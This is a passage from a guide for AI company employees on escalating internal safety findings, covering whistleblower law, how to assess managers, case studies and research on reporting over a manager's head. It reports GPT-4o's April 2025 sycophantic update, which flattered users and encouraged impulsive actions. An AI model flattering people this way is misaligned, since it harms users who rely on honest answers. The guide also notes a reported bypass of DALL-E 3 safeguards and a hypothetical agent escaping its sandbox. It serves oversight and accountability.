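The two groups disagree about how OpenAI handles reports that accuse executives. The institute gives OpenAI a score of 10 for having a separate channel, while AIWI says the policy doesn't commit to a separate escalation process for misconduct involving senior leadership. OpenAI's 2025 survey answers may explain the difference. The company told the institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, but its 2026 policy doesn't list either as a contact. An employee with a finding about the chief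 executive should ask Compliance whether a direct route to the board still exists, or ask a lawyer if Compliance is too close to the chief executive.

Only Google scores any points for appeals, but outsiders can't check the internal rules behind that score. Meta's overall score more than doubled after it answered the institute's survey, which it hadn't done for the previous edition, so the rise may reflect better information rather than better routes. The 0.3-point gap between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is too small for a finder to learn much from it.

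All nine companies in the index score 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a safety report reaches a board, or how long it takes.

### What SB 53 guarantees

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. AIWI points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies usually employ people at will, which means they can dismiss someone without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it.

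California's SB 53 gives some employees rights that don't depend on company policy. It protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Act's definitions of those incidents and risks set a high threshold.

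Inside the company, the Act protects disclosures to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A direct manager therefore counts, so an employee doesn't have to go higher to gain protection. An employee who skips a tier to tell a vice-president in the same line is probably protected too. Telling a friend on another team is riskier, because the friend may have no authority over either the employee or the problem.

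Of the findings graded earlier, a skipped evaluation most easily falls under the Act. If the developer's published safety framework requires the evaluation, skipping it may be a violation even if the model turns out to be safe. An agent that reaches outside systems might also fall under the Act, depending on what it could do. A chatbot that gives wrong doses probably would not, no matter how many people it harmed in separate incidents.

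The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might find a problem. A safety evaluator is probably covered, but a product engineer who finds the same fault may not be. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law may help employees outside the definition if they report a suspected violation of law, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

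Large developers, which the Act defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees an anonymous internal process. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This makes the channel more useful for findings about executives, although an accused executive could still hear about the report some other way.

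Quarterly sharing is too slow for an urgent finding. If an employee files a report the day after a quarterly briefing, the company could lawfully wait almost three months to show it to the directors. By then, any SB 53 deadline for reporting the same event to the state would have passed. The anonymous channel creates a record and ensures that directors eventually see the report, but someone still has to call the people who can stop the system.

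AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the required notice to employees of their rights. The law requires all three regardless, and the company may already do them, but an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know to expect a monthly update. OpenAI doesn't limit its anonymous channel to covered employees. A product engineer can use it, but that doesn't make her a covered employee under the Act.

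The Act may change. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. According to him, the bill would retroactively void most of California's frontier AI law, including its requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. He doesn't say what would happen to the internal reporting channel.

### Federal and European law

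US federal law can treat an internal report very differently from how SB 53 does. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a company had dismissed a vice-president after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but before he told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, didn't protect him because it covers only people who have reported to the SEC. AIWI lists the ruling among the things AI staff should understand before they report internally.

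The ruling concerns only one provision of securities law, and another federal statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects some internal reports at publicly traded companies. Most AI safety findings have nothing to do with securities, but the ruling becomes relevant if, for example, a company told investors that it had completed a safety test and an employee discovers that it hadn't. A covered employee in California who reports that discovery only to a vice-president might have protection under SB 53 but none under Dodd-Frank. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, and a finding that involves securities law is a good reason to do so.

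The European Union protects a wider group. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* says that the EU's protections against retaliation extend to reports of AI Act violations from 2 August 2026. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers where the law requires it. It also promises to reveal a reporter's identity only to authorised personnel, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure. In the main policy, OpenAI promises other staff only that it will share names with a limited number of people who need to know.

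In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect some reports of dangers that no current law prohibits. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that includes such protections, arguing that it might expose trade secrets.

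The bill would cover current and former employees as well as independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, of violations of federal law, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The last category could include the chatbot's wrong doses if the company knew about them and did nothing.

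## Judging whether the lower tiers will act

The law can protect a finder who goes over a manager's head, but whether she needs to depends on the manager. The manager's likeability is a poor guide to that. An abrasive team lead with the right permissions may repair the faulty system within hours, which a kind and honest one without access can't do.

### What to check about a manager

Trust here means how likely a manager is to get the problem behind a particular finding fixed, or to pass the finding on intact, before the delay does much harm. It depends on the manager's authority, technical understanding, conflicts of interest, track record and speed, and the person who found the problem can check each of these separately.

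Authority is the easiest to check, and checking it doesn't require judging anyone's character. Someone at that tier must be able to change the system, hold the launch, or tell another team to do so. A team lead whose group trains a model may have no control over the filter that another group runs in front of it. To find out who does, the finder can look up who approved the last change to the filter.

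A manager may have the authority to act and still not see why the finding matters. The finder can usually tell by asking the manager what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose the finding is that a chatbot recommends adult doses of medicine for small children. A manager who answers that some users will get a poor reply hasn't understood it. The finder should first consider whether the report was unclear, since a clearer one may be all the manager needs.

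A manager can have a conflict of interest because she is responsible for a launch date, has a bonus at stake or introduced the fault herself. Release calendars show launch dates, and change logs show who made the faulty change. Pay is usually private, though staff often know whether a team's yearly goals include the launch. A manager with a conflict may still act on the finding, but knowing about the conflict helps the finder decide which of her statements to check. If she promises to restore a filter today, anyone can test it tomorrow. If she says the fault is harmless, the finder should ask for evidence or consult someone with no stake in the launch date. If she is implicated in the fault, that may be a reason to skip her tier.

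The finder can judge the manager's record by looking at what happened to earlier findings. Ten quickly closed bug reports are weak evidence of how a manager will treat a finding that delays a launch. One earlier finding that had a downside for the manager is better evidence, and colleagues may remember it even if the issue tracker doesn't show the downside. Earlier findings also show how fast the manager usually acts, which the finder can compare with how fast the harm is growing.

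Strength in one of these areas doesn't make up for a gap in another. The judgment also applies to only one finding at a time, because a team lead who is the best person to tell about a crashing test script may be the worst person to tell about an evaluation she decided to skip.

Published advice for AI staff mostly concerns the company as a whole. AIWI suggests that insiders look at how the company has treated people who spoke up, whether the report fits the leadership's commercial objectives, and how likely senior managers are to know already. The last question is also useful for a single finding. If the vice-president already has all the facts, sending them again won't help, and the finder needs either new evidence or a different decision-maker.

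### Four ways a tier can fail

Managers at a tier may be unable or unwilling to act, or may pass the finding on only in a weaker form. They may also obstruct it by trying to keep it from reaching anyone else. These failures can look alike for the first few days, and each has a possible harmless explanation that the finder should rule out.

| The tier | What the finder sees | Harmless explanation | Response |
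|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot act | Sympathy, a referral, a closed ticket | Another team owns the system | Ask who owns it, and ask the manager to help hand it over |
| Will not act | A refusal, or a promise with no work behind it | The manager knows something the finder doesn't | Ask for the reason and check it |
| Softens the message | Senior managers have heard of the problem but aren't worried | Each person shortened it in good faith | Send the original document upward, with the doubts and the request at the top |
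| Obstructs | An order to delete logs, stop testing or tell nobody | A legal or confidentiality duty limits who may know | Preserve the evidence lawfully and use a route the manager doesn't control |

A finder who treats a powerless manager as an obstructor loses an ally who might have known exactly whom to call. Patiently helping a manager who really is obstructing gives that manager more time to do it.

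An order to keep quiet isn't always obstruction. For example, there are good reasons to involve few people in a misconduct investigation. The finder can ask who is handling the matter and whether she may give that person her evidence. A manager with a legitimate reason should be able to name someone.

### Could not act: Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, found in his own testing what he believed was a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator used in Microsoft's Copilot Designer. On 1 December 2023 he told his leadership team, who asked him to report it in Microsoft's security incident system as well. He did, and got a reply the same day. According to the text he gave GeekWire, the responder said that the team monitored Microsoft's network and accounts, that the issue affected neither, that he should try OpenAI's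 website, and that the case was being closed.

The security team was probably right that it couldn't repair DALL-E 3, but it closed the case without passing it to anyone at Microsoft who could act on it. Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December and says he received no reply. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model, and promptly told Microsoft about it. His manager then told him that the legal department demanded he remove the letter. Jones deleted it and says he never got an explanation.

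His later findings concerned Microsoft's own product, Copilot Designer. The prompt "car accident" alone sometimes led it to add a sexualised image of a woman. Jones reported problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, and on 14 February 2024 he posted on an internal channel for reaching senior leaders, where the post drew more than 70,000 views. He also met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to a committee of Microsoft's board. In the letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), he says one of the product's leaders told him that the Office didn't forward them reports about their products. Reports sent to the Office's address went to five employees and received no tracking numbers.

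If that is accurate, Jones had been sending findings to an office that neither fixed the product nor told the people who could. Microsoft couldn't retrain DALL-E 3 by itself, but it could presumably have added safeguards like ChatGPT's. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports Jones's view that those safeguards already dealt with many of the same problems. Jones had also proposed smaller steps, such as a warning in the product and a "Mature 17+" rating for the Android app. Once he reached the product's managers, lack of authority no longer explained the lack of action. They may have been unwilling to act, or they may have judged the same images less serious than he did.

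Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated the original finding, which he reported in December, and that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. Microsoft also said that one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI. These statements don't settle whether ordinary prompts produced harmful images, which was the larger part of his complaint by March.

An engineer who is told that a fault belongs to another company should ask which parts of the repair her own company still controls. For Copilot Designer, these included the filters, the warnings, the age rating and the decision to keep offering the product. An engineer could raise any of these with the product team, even though the model was OpenAI's.

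### Chose not to act: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that its responses were pleasing to users even when that was bad for them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

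Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version, reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the choice as whether to hold back the update on the testers' subjective impressions alone. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

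OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

Nothing in this account, which is OpenAI's own, suggests bad faith. Whoever made the decision had the authority, had heard the testers, and had numbers that supported a different conclusion from theirs. The account doesn't identify the people who decided or their tier, so outsiders can't tell whether a more senior manager would have chosen differently.

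The evidence that outweighed the testers was weak. A model that flatters people is likely to do well when people say which model they prefer. The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. No pre-launch evaluation measured sycophancy, so the good results came from tests of other things. When a manager rejects a finding because the tests look fine, the finder should ask whether any of those tests could have detected the fault.

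The testers' warnings were weak too. Nobody doing the hands-on testing had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A manager can't easily weigh a feeling that something is off against a chart. Twenty conversations in which the new model praised an obviously bad plan, shown beside the old model's answers, would have been a finding. It is also easy to overrate the testers in hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be harmless.

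OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. A tester there can cite that commitment if told that impressions don't count.

### Lost in the middle: the Columbia images

The space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented case of a warning that weakened as it moved up through management. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after liftoff, insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck its left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had captured the damage clearly, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three separate requests for these images.

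| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the group studying the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | Hale agreed to explore it and called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin telephoned the Defense Department but said he was only gathering information |
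| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Programme managers saw it as a non-critical engineering wish |

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. On the morning of 22 January, Austin told her about the calls he and Hale had made. Ham then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. All said they hadn't requested any and knew of no official request. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had never directly asked the engineers assessing the damage whether the request was theirs, and they took the cancellation as a final refusal. On 1 February, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

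Ham's account fits much of this. In Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), she says she never received a formal request for satellite images. CBS News reported that Rocha later regretted not speaking up. The engineers believed they had asked and management had refused, while Ham had looked for a request and found no official one.

The technical warning lost force in a similar way. Engineers estimated the damage with software calibrated on debris of up to three cubic inches, although they thought the foam was about 400 times that size. The software predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers had reasons to think it overestimated damage, so they assumed the foam had not gone through the shuttle's skin, but they knew how uncertain this was. Rocha wrote that without better pictures the answers could range from "acceptable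 to not-acceptable to horrible". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that nobody ever fully presented those assumptions and doubts to the Mission Management Team.

Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers regarded as an expert on the shuttle's heat protection, did reassure them about the foam strike. He had written that it "should not be a problem". He knew the tiles well, but he was not an expert on the material along the wing's leading edge, which the foam may have hit. A manager who seeks technical advice may still ask someone whose expertise is close to the problem but doesn't cover it.

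Ham also had a conflict of interest. She was a launch integration manager for the next flight, which NASA's rules would delay if the foam counted as a serious unsolved problem. NASA was trying to meet a fixed date in February 2004 for a major part of the space station, and the schedule had no slack. Ham had attended the review that accepted the argument for flying despite earlier foam losses, and hadn't questioned it there, though she privately called it "lousy" during Columbia's flight. The board concluded that the schedule may have begun to influence managers' decisions, but did not claim that anyone knowingly risked the crew.

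NASA's safety office did not give the engineers a route independent of the shuttle's managers. A safety manager at headquarters raised the possibility of getting military images of the shuttle with NASA's highest-ranking safety official, who left the matter to those managers. A separate reporting channel at an AI company can fail in the same way if the people running it respond to a finding by asking the launch team whether they are worried.

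Three partial requests were easier to cancel than one complete request would have been. Rocha's email was the most explicit, and in it he named senior managers who could approach the military, but he sent it through the engineering department. If the team assessing the damage had told Ham in a single message that it could not judge the danger without photographs, it would have answered the question she was asking that morning.

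### Why bad news weakens on the way up

People hold back bad news even when they did nothing to cause it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the "MUM effect" in 1970, after experiments in which students passed on good news to another student more readily than bad news. The experiments support a general reluctance, but the students had no careers at stake and no rank over one another, so the results can't show how strong the reluctance is between an engineer and a vice-president.

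For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews at a multinational technology company. They chose two manufacturing units and two research and development units whose staff had given sharply different answers to a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. An approachable team lead may therefore hear less than she expects if her staff think the director makes speaking up risky or pointless.

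Employees' reasons for staying silent differed by level of management. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Psych Safety's summary of the study, says that with an immediate boss, they cited futility about 1.8 times as often as fear. Those who cited futility expected the boss to be unable to act. With more senior leaders, fear was more common, and employees who thought speaking up was pointless put it down to the leaders' lack of interest.

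These are employees' beliefs, and the interviews don't show how often they were correct. Psych Safety attributes much of the fear of senior leaders to habitual deference to authority, and little of it to anything a particular leader had done. So a researcher's nervousness about a vice-president is weak evidence that the vice-president would react badly. Her belief that her team lead is powerless is also worth checking, and asking about the lead's permissions may settle it in a minute.

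The study also found that the most influential level of management depended on who could resolve a unit's main uncertainties. This was the plant director in manufacturing and the divisional leader in research and development. AI laboratories look more like research and development units, which would make the leaders of their research divisions especially important to whether staff speak up. But two units in one company are weak evidence for that.

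Managers also miss things without meaning to. MacMillan et al. (2020) point out that leaders face many demands at once and must neglect some of them. If a manager receives 200 messages in a day, two days of silence about one of them may only mean that she hasn't read it.

### Low-risk tests of a manager

A finder can learn a lot about whether a manager will act by asking for a decision, a reason and a date. She might write, "Can you restore the old filter settings today? If not, why, and when will you look at it again?" This sounds like an ordinary work request and doesn't accuse anyone.

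The manager's answer often shows which kind of problem the finder has. "That filter isn't ours" suggests that the manager lacks the authority to act, and a reason that misdescribes the fault suggests that the manager doesn't understand it. If the manager refuses because another team's filter already catches the bad answers, the finder can check that claim with a few prompts. "Let's keep an eye on it" is not a decision, so the finder should ask again and say what she needs the manager to decide.

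After a conversation, a short written note helps both the finder and the manager. It might say that the manager will restore the settings by four o'clock and the finder will rerun the failed prompts at five. If the manager remembers the conversation differently, she can say so while it still matters.

When a manager offers to take a finding higher, the finder should try to see the message the manager sends. The finder can offer to draft it, or ask for a copy in order to answer technical questions. The parts most worth comparing with the finder's own account are the size of the harm, the uncertainty and the request. For example, the finder might write, "We don't know whether this affects children," and the vice-president might receive, "There is no known effect on children." Both sentences may be true, but the new wording would reassure a vice-president who would have been worried by the original.

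It makes sense to try these tests on small findings first, when a bad result does little harm, though a manager may behave differently once a launch is at stake. If harm is already under way, the finder shouldn't spend a day testing her manager. If she has specific reason to think the manager would destroy evidence, she should secure it before asking for a decision, because the request would warn the manager.

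The cases and research above suggest these tests, but none of the studies evaluated them. The tests' main advantage is that a useful answer helps get the problem fixed even if the test was unnecessary.

### What one refusal proves

A manager's refusal to act on a finding is usually weak evidence of bad faith, though it feels stronger, especially to someone who has spent a week on the finding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 in every 1,000 managers are inclined to bury serious findings and reject nine in ten of them. The other 950 are honest but still reject three in ten, because they have better information than the finder or judge the risk differently. If each manager receives one serious finding, 45 of the first group and 285 of the second will reject it. The chance that a given refusal came from a manager inclined to bury findings is then about 14 per cent.

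If the same manager rejects three separate serious findings, the chance rises to about 59 per cent, provided each rejection is an independent judgment. Asking three times about one finding doesn't have this effect, because an honest manager will probably give the same answer for the same reason each time.

A manager's refusal to explain is stronger evidence of bad faith than a refusal to act, because most honest managers can give a reason for not acting. Suppose that one manager in 20 buries findings, and that six in ten of those managers would reject a finding without saying why, compared with one in 20 honest managers. A single unexplained refusal would then put the chance of bad faith at about 39 per cent. That is high enough to justify caution, but the manager is still more likely to be honest than not.

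The person who found the fault rarely has to determine the manager's motive. She can tell the manager that they disagree and that she would like the director to decide. Both statements are true whether the manager is hiding the fault or has judged it differently.

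## What it costs to escalate too high

Asking the director to decide does little harm if the decision is the director's to make. If the manager would have fixed the fault that afternoon, going to the director can leave users exposed to it for longer, reduce the finder's credibility and make the manager less helpful next time. Most of the evidence on these harms comes from credit unions, university offices, economic theory and tornado warnings, and hardly any comes from AI companies, so it is a better guide to how the harms arise than to how large they would be in an AI company.

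### Losing the quiet fix

Suppose an engineer notices that a chatbot's filter has stopped catching questions about mixing dangerous household chemicals because a colleague set a threshold too high. If she tells him, he can correct it within a few hours.

If the engineer tells a vice-president, the colleague has to explain himself before he repairs anything. The vice-president asks for a briefing on how long the fault was live, who approved the change and whether the company has to report it. Because the answers could have legal consequences, she also calls a lawyer, who may tell the team to stop discussing the fault in writing. The colleague would have admitted his mistake to the engineer, but now he has to defend his decision to people who influence his pay. After the meetings, the vice-president hands the repair back to him because he is the one who knows the filter.

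AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest rather than the whistleblower's. A lawyer may therefore want to limit what staff write about a fault just when the engineers need to document it in more detail.

The evidence that nearby people make better recipients is indirect. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) studied nine North American credit unions, which are banks owned by their members. The researchers surveyed 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches, each with 5 to 15 staff and one manager. Employees marked the people they went to with ideas for improvement. About a year later, senior executives rated how well each branch had performed.

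For each additional employee who took ideas to the branch's own manager, the branch's rating was 0.20 points higher, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had adjusted for branch size, the manager's past performance and several other differences. Branches whose staff took more of their ideas to one another got lower ratings. Taking ideas to the managers of other branches made no measurable difference to the rating of the employees' own branch.

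The researchers did not measure ideas that went to the boss's boss, although the title makes the study sound like a warning against going over the boss's head. The ideas they asked about were ways to attract business or satisfy customers, which have little in common with a report of a dangerous fault. Some of the link may also run the other way, if staff bring more ideas to managers who already run their branches well.

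Detert and colleagues explain their results by whether the person spoken to has the power to act. They also asked 117 managers and professionals from many industries to describe times when they had spoken up. In half of the cases involving a direct boss, the boss controlled the money or the decision needed to address the problem. With coworkers, this was true in only 21 per cent of cases. This explanation is a reason to take the finding to the team lead if they control the faulty filter, and to go past them if they don't.

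A coworker can also be the right person. In field studies of insurance sales staff and of employees in several industries, Burris, McClean and colleagues (2022), in *The Agency to Implement Voice*, found that the competence of the person who received an idea mattered as well as their rank. Competent managers used the resources they controlled to help get ideas carried out, and competent peers helped through their advice and ability to act. The colleague who maintains the filter fits the description of a competent peer. However, these studies compared bosses with peers and did not cover vice-presidents.

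### Counting the handovers

An engineer can estimate the delay from escalating too high by counting handovers. Suppose she emails the chief executive about a chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses. A vice-president and a director sit between the chief executive and the team lead who can block those answers. Her email is the first handover. The chief executive's question then takes three handovers to reach the team lead, the reply takes three to return, and the instruction to block the answers takes three more. The team lead starts work after ten handovers, but a message directly from the engineer would have taken one.

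More generally, if the recipient sits *n* tiers above the person who can make the repair, and every tier relays every message, the repair starts after 3*n* + 1 handovers. If each handover takes two working hours, mostly because the message sits unread, the route through the chief executive takes 20 working hours and the direct route takes two. If the wrong doses injure two people a day, they injure four or five more people in the extra time, which is a little over two working days.

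Most of this delay comes from relaying messages through other people. A chief executive who calls the team lead directly can ask the question, hear the answer and give the instruction in one conversation. An engineer who knows an executive works this way has less reason to worry about delay.

The number of handovers also reverses when the team lead can't act. If only the chief executive can stop a launch, a finding that starts with the team lead takes four handovers to get there, while a finding sent directly to the chief executive takes one.

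Escalating too high can delay the report, because the finder may consult other people first. Among the professionals questioned by Detert and colleagues, people who went to their own boss had discussed the matter with someone else first in 46 per cent of the cases where the order was clear. The figure was 70 per cent for people who went to managers outside their chain of command. They often used these conversations to check that they were right and to collect evidence, which probably improved what they said. Those managers were in other parts of the company and not necessarily more senior, so an engineer writing to her own vice-president might behave differently.

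### One false alarm in front of a vice-president

A false alarm can damage an engineer's credibility more with a vice-president, who may hear one finding from that engineer in a year, than with a team lead, who may hear 20. As an invented example, suppose both start by treating an unknown engineer as someone with two sound reports out of three. After the team lead hears 20 reports, 18 of them sound, the engineer's record is 20 out of 23, or 87 per cent. One more false alarm lowers it to 20 out of 24, or 83 per cent. If the vice-president hears only the false alarm, her estimate falls from 67 per cent to two out of four, or 50 per cent.

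That assumes people keep careful count. Research on tornado warnings offers some evidence of what people do after false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal.

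Most earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect, and later results are mixed. Simmons and Sutter worked from casualty figures, so they had to infer that people were ignoring warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of the event what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how people responded to a warning but not how frequent they thought false alarms were, so it is hard to believe that they were simply counting false alarms and losing trust.

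Unlike a family deciding whether to go down to the cellar, a vice-president can ask for the logs and have somebody reproduce the fault. She also knows who sent the warning, which could make her more forgiving of a careful engineer or less forgiving of a careless one. The tornado studies make it plausible that false alarms weaken later warnings, but an engineer can't use them to estimate how much one mistaken email would hurt her credibility.

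Trainor and colleagues found that people disagree widely about what a false alarm is, and the same confusion can arise inside a company. If a team repairs a faulty filter an hour before anyone would have exploited it, the vice-president may remember only that she received an urgent email and nothing happened. A short follow-up message explaining the fault and what the repair changed would help.

People who go over a manager's head also have a reason to exaggerate. Jeffrey Kassing, a communication researcher at Arizona State University, calls going around or above one's boss *circumvention*. In 2009 he published an analysis of questionnaires from about 150 employees in one large American city. According to *Why Employees Break the Chain of Command* in strategy+business, the employees knew they were breaking the chain of command, and some felt they had to justify it by magnifying the problem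 or stressing how unethical it was.

Exaggeration of this kind can turn a sound finding into a false alarm. Suppose a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in 12 of 50 tests, and an engineer tells the vice-president that the fault is poisoning users. If nobody followed the advice, her claim is false. She could have reported the test result and said she didn't know whether anyone had followed the advice, which would have been accurate either way.

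### The bypassed manager

When an engineer bypasses a team lead, the lead usually still has to make the repair, and the engineer still has to work for her. ASU News' *Workplace situations provide research fodder* describes Kassing's analysis of about 140 people who discussed going around or above a supervisor. He found that doing so is sometimes appropriate but risky, and can damage the relationship with the supervisor. These people were all describing a bypass, so their accounts can't show how the relationships would have fared without one.

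Some of those relationships were probably poor already. In Kassing's 2009 study, the most common reason for going over the boss's head was that the employee had raised a problem and the boss had shown little concern or had made a promise and not kept it. Others complained that the boss managed schedules or performance reviews badly, or described harassment and other misconduct. In *Leapfrogging At Work* (2020), a study of 131 university support staff, the quality of the employee's relationship with the boss was one of the two strongest predictors of attempts to impress the boss's boss. If poor relationships lead people to bypass their bosses, the bypass didn't cause all of the damage blamed on it.

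The other strong predictor was Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends. This helps explain a manager's suspicion when a subordinate writes to her boss. At first she knows only that the subordinate has written, which an ambitious person would also do. The study was about ingratiation and self-promotion, so it doesn't suggest that people who report safety faults are manipulative.

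A manager who is bypassed can do more than resent it. ESMT Berlin's *Should you keep your boss in the loop when connecting with people* describes how some managers undermine subordinates who build working contacts in other departments. Managers may develop a strong sense of control over their teams, partly because their own results depend on the team's. Reporting a fault over a manager's head would seem more threatening than working with another department.

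The usual advice is to keep the manager informed, which de Vries recommends in *Going around your boss* for the sake of the working relationship. Notifying the manager at the same time as escalating follows this advice.

### Why a company might forbid skip-level reports

Some companies discourage staff from communicating with anyone above their own manager. One explanation is that senior managers would otherwise receive more messages than they could handle. The economists Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, offer another, which is that a manager who fears losing his job to a subordinate has a reason to hire a weak one. Their model has a principal (here a director), a manager and a worker, and runs as follows:

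1. The director hires a manager, who may be good or bad at the job. The manager learns which as soon as he starts, but the director doesn't.
2. The manager recruits and trains a worker. He chooses α, the probability that the worker will be good.
3. The two of them work on a project, which succeeds or fails. The director sees the result but can't see who contributed what.
4. If the worker is good and the manager is bad, the worker can prove it. The proof reaches the director with probability φ. Under a strict chain of command φ is 0, and with completely open communication it is 1.
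5. If the proof arrives, the director promotes the worker into the manager's job. If it doesn't, she keeps the manager after a success and replaces him after a failure.

A bad manager therefore keeps his job only if the project succeeds and no proof gets through. Let *g* be the chance of success when he has a good worker and *b* the chance when he has a weak one, with *g* larger than *b*. His chance of staying is

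α(1 − φ)*g* + (1 − α)*b*

A good worker improves his chances only while (1 − φ)*g* is larger than *b*. The table uses invented values of 40 per cent for *g* and 20 per cent for *b*.

| Chance that the worker's proof gets through | Bad manager's chance of staying, with a good worker | With a weak worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 10% | 20% |

The manager wants the best worker he can find if the proof can't get through, but if it gets through three times out of four, hiring a good worker halves the manager's chance of keeping his position.

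The manager also bears a cost of *k*₀α² + *k*₁(1 − α)². Here *k*₀ measures the effort of finding and training a good worker, and *k*₁ measures how hard it is to get a weak one past the director. Let Δ be the pay he would lose with his job, and δ the weight he gives to the future. He then chooses

α = [2*k*₁ + δΔ((1 − φ)*g* − *b*)] / [2(*k*₀ + *k*₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. More openness never raises α, and it lowers α faster when more pay is at stake.

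More openness makes a good worker more likely to expose a bad manager, but it also leads bad managers to hire fewer good workers. Friebel and Raith show that a strict chain of command is more profitable for the company than complete openness if the director has no control over hiring (*k*₁ = 0), the future matters no more than the present, and openness has no benefit besides catching bad managers.

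The last condition doesn't hold for safety findings. Early news that an agent has left its sandbox is valuable whether or not the manager is any good. In the model, the larger such benefits are, the more open the company should be. A company could accept the whole argument and still let safety reports skip tiers. It could also reduce the manager's fear directly, for instance by letting others share in hiring decisions or paying severance to a manager who loses his job to a subordinate.

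In the model, the worker's message is always that she would do the manager's job better. An engineer reporting a broken filter doesn't have to suggest anything like that. Her manager has less to fear if she describes the fault without saying who should have caught it.

Friebel and Raith did not test their model on data from firms. They cite management writers who describe the resentment of bypassed managers, and a 1997 survey in which only 9 per cent of 305 firms had subordinates appraise their managers, though firms may have had other reasons to avoid such appraisals. But the model points to a cost that no single finder would notice. A team lead who fears exposure might teach her staff less, or keep them away from test results, and then fewer of them would find anything.

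### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

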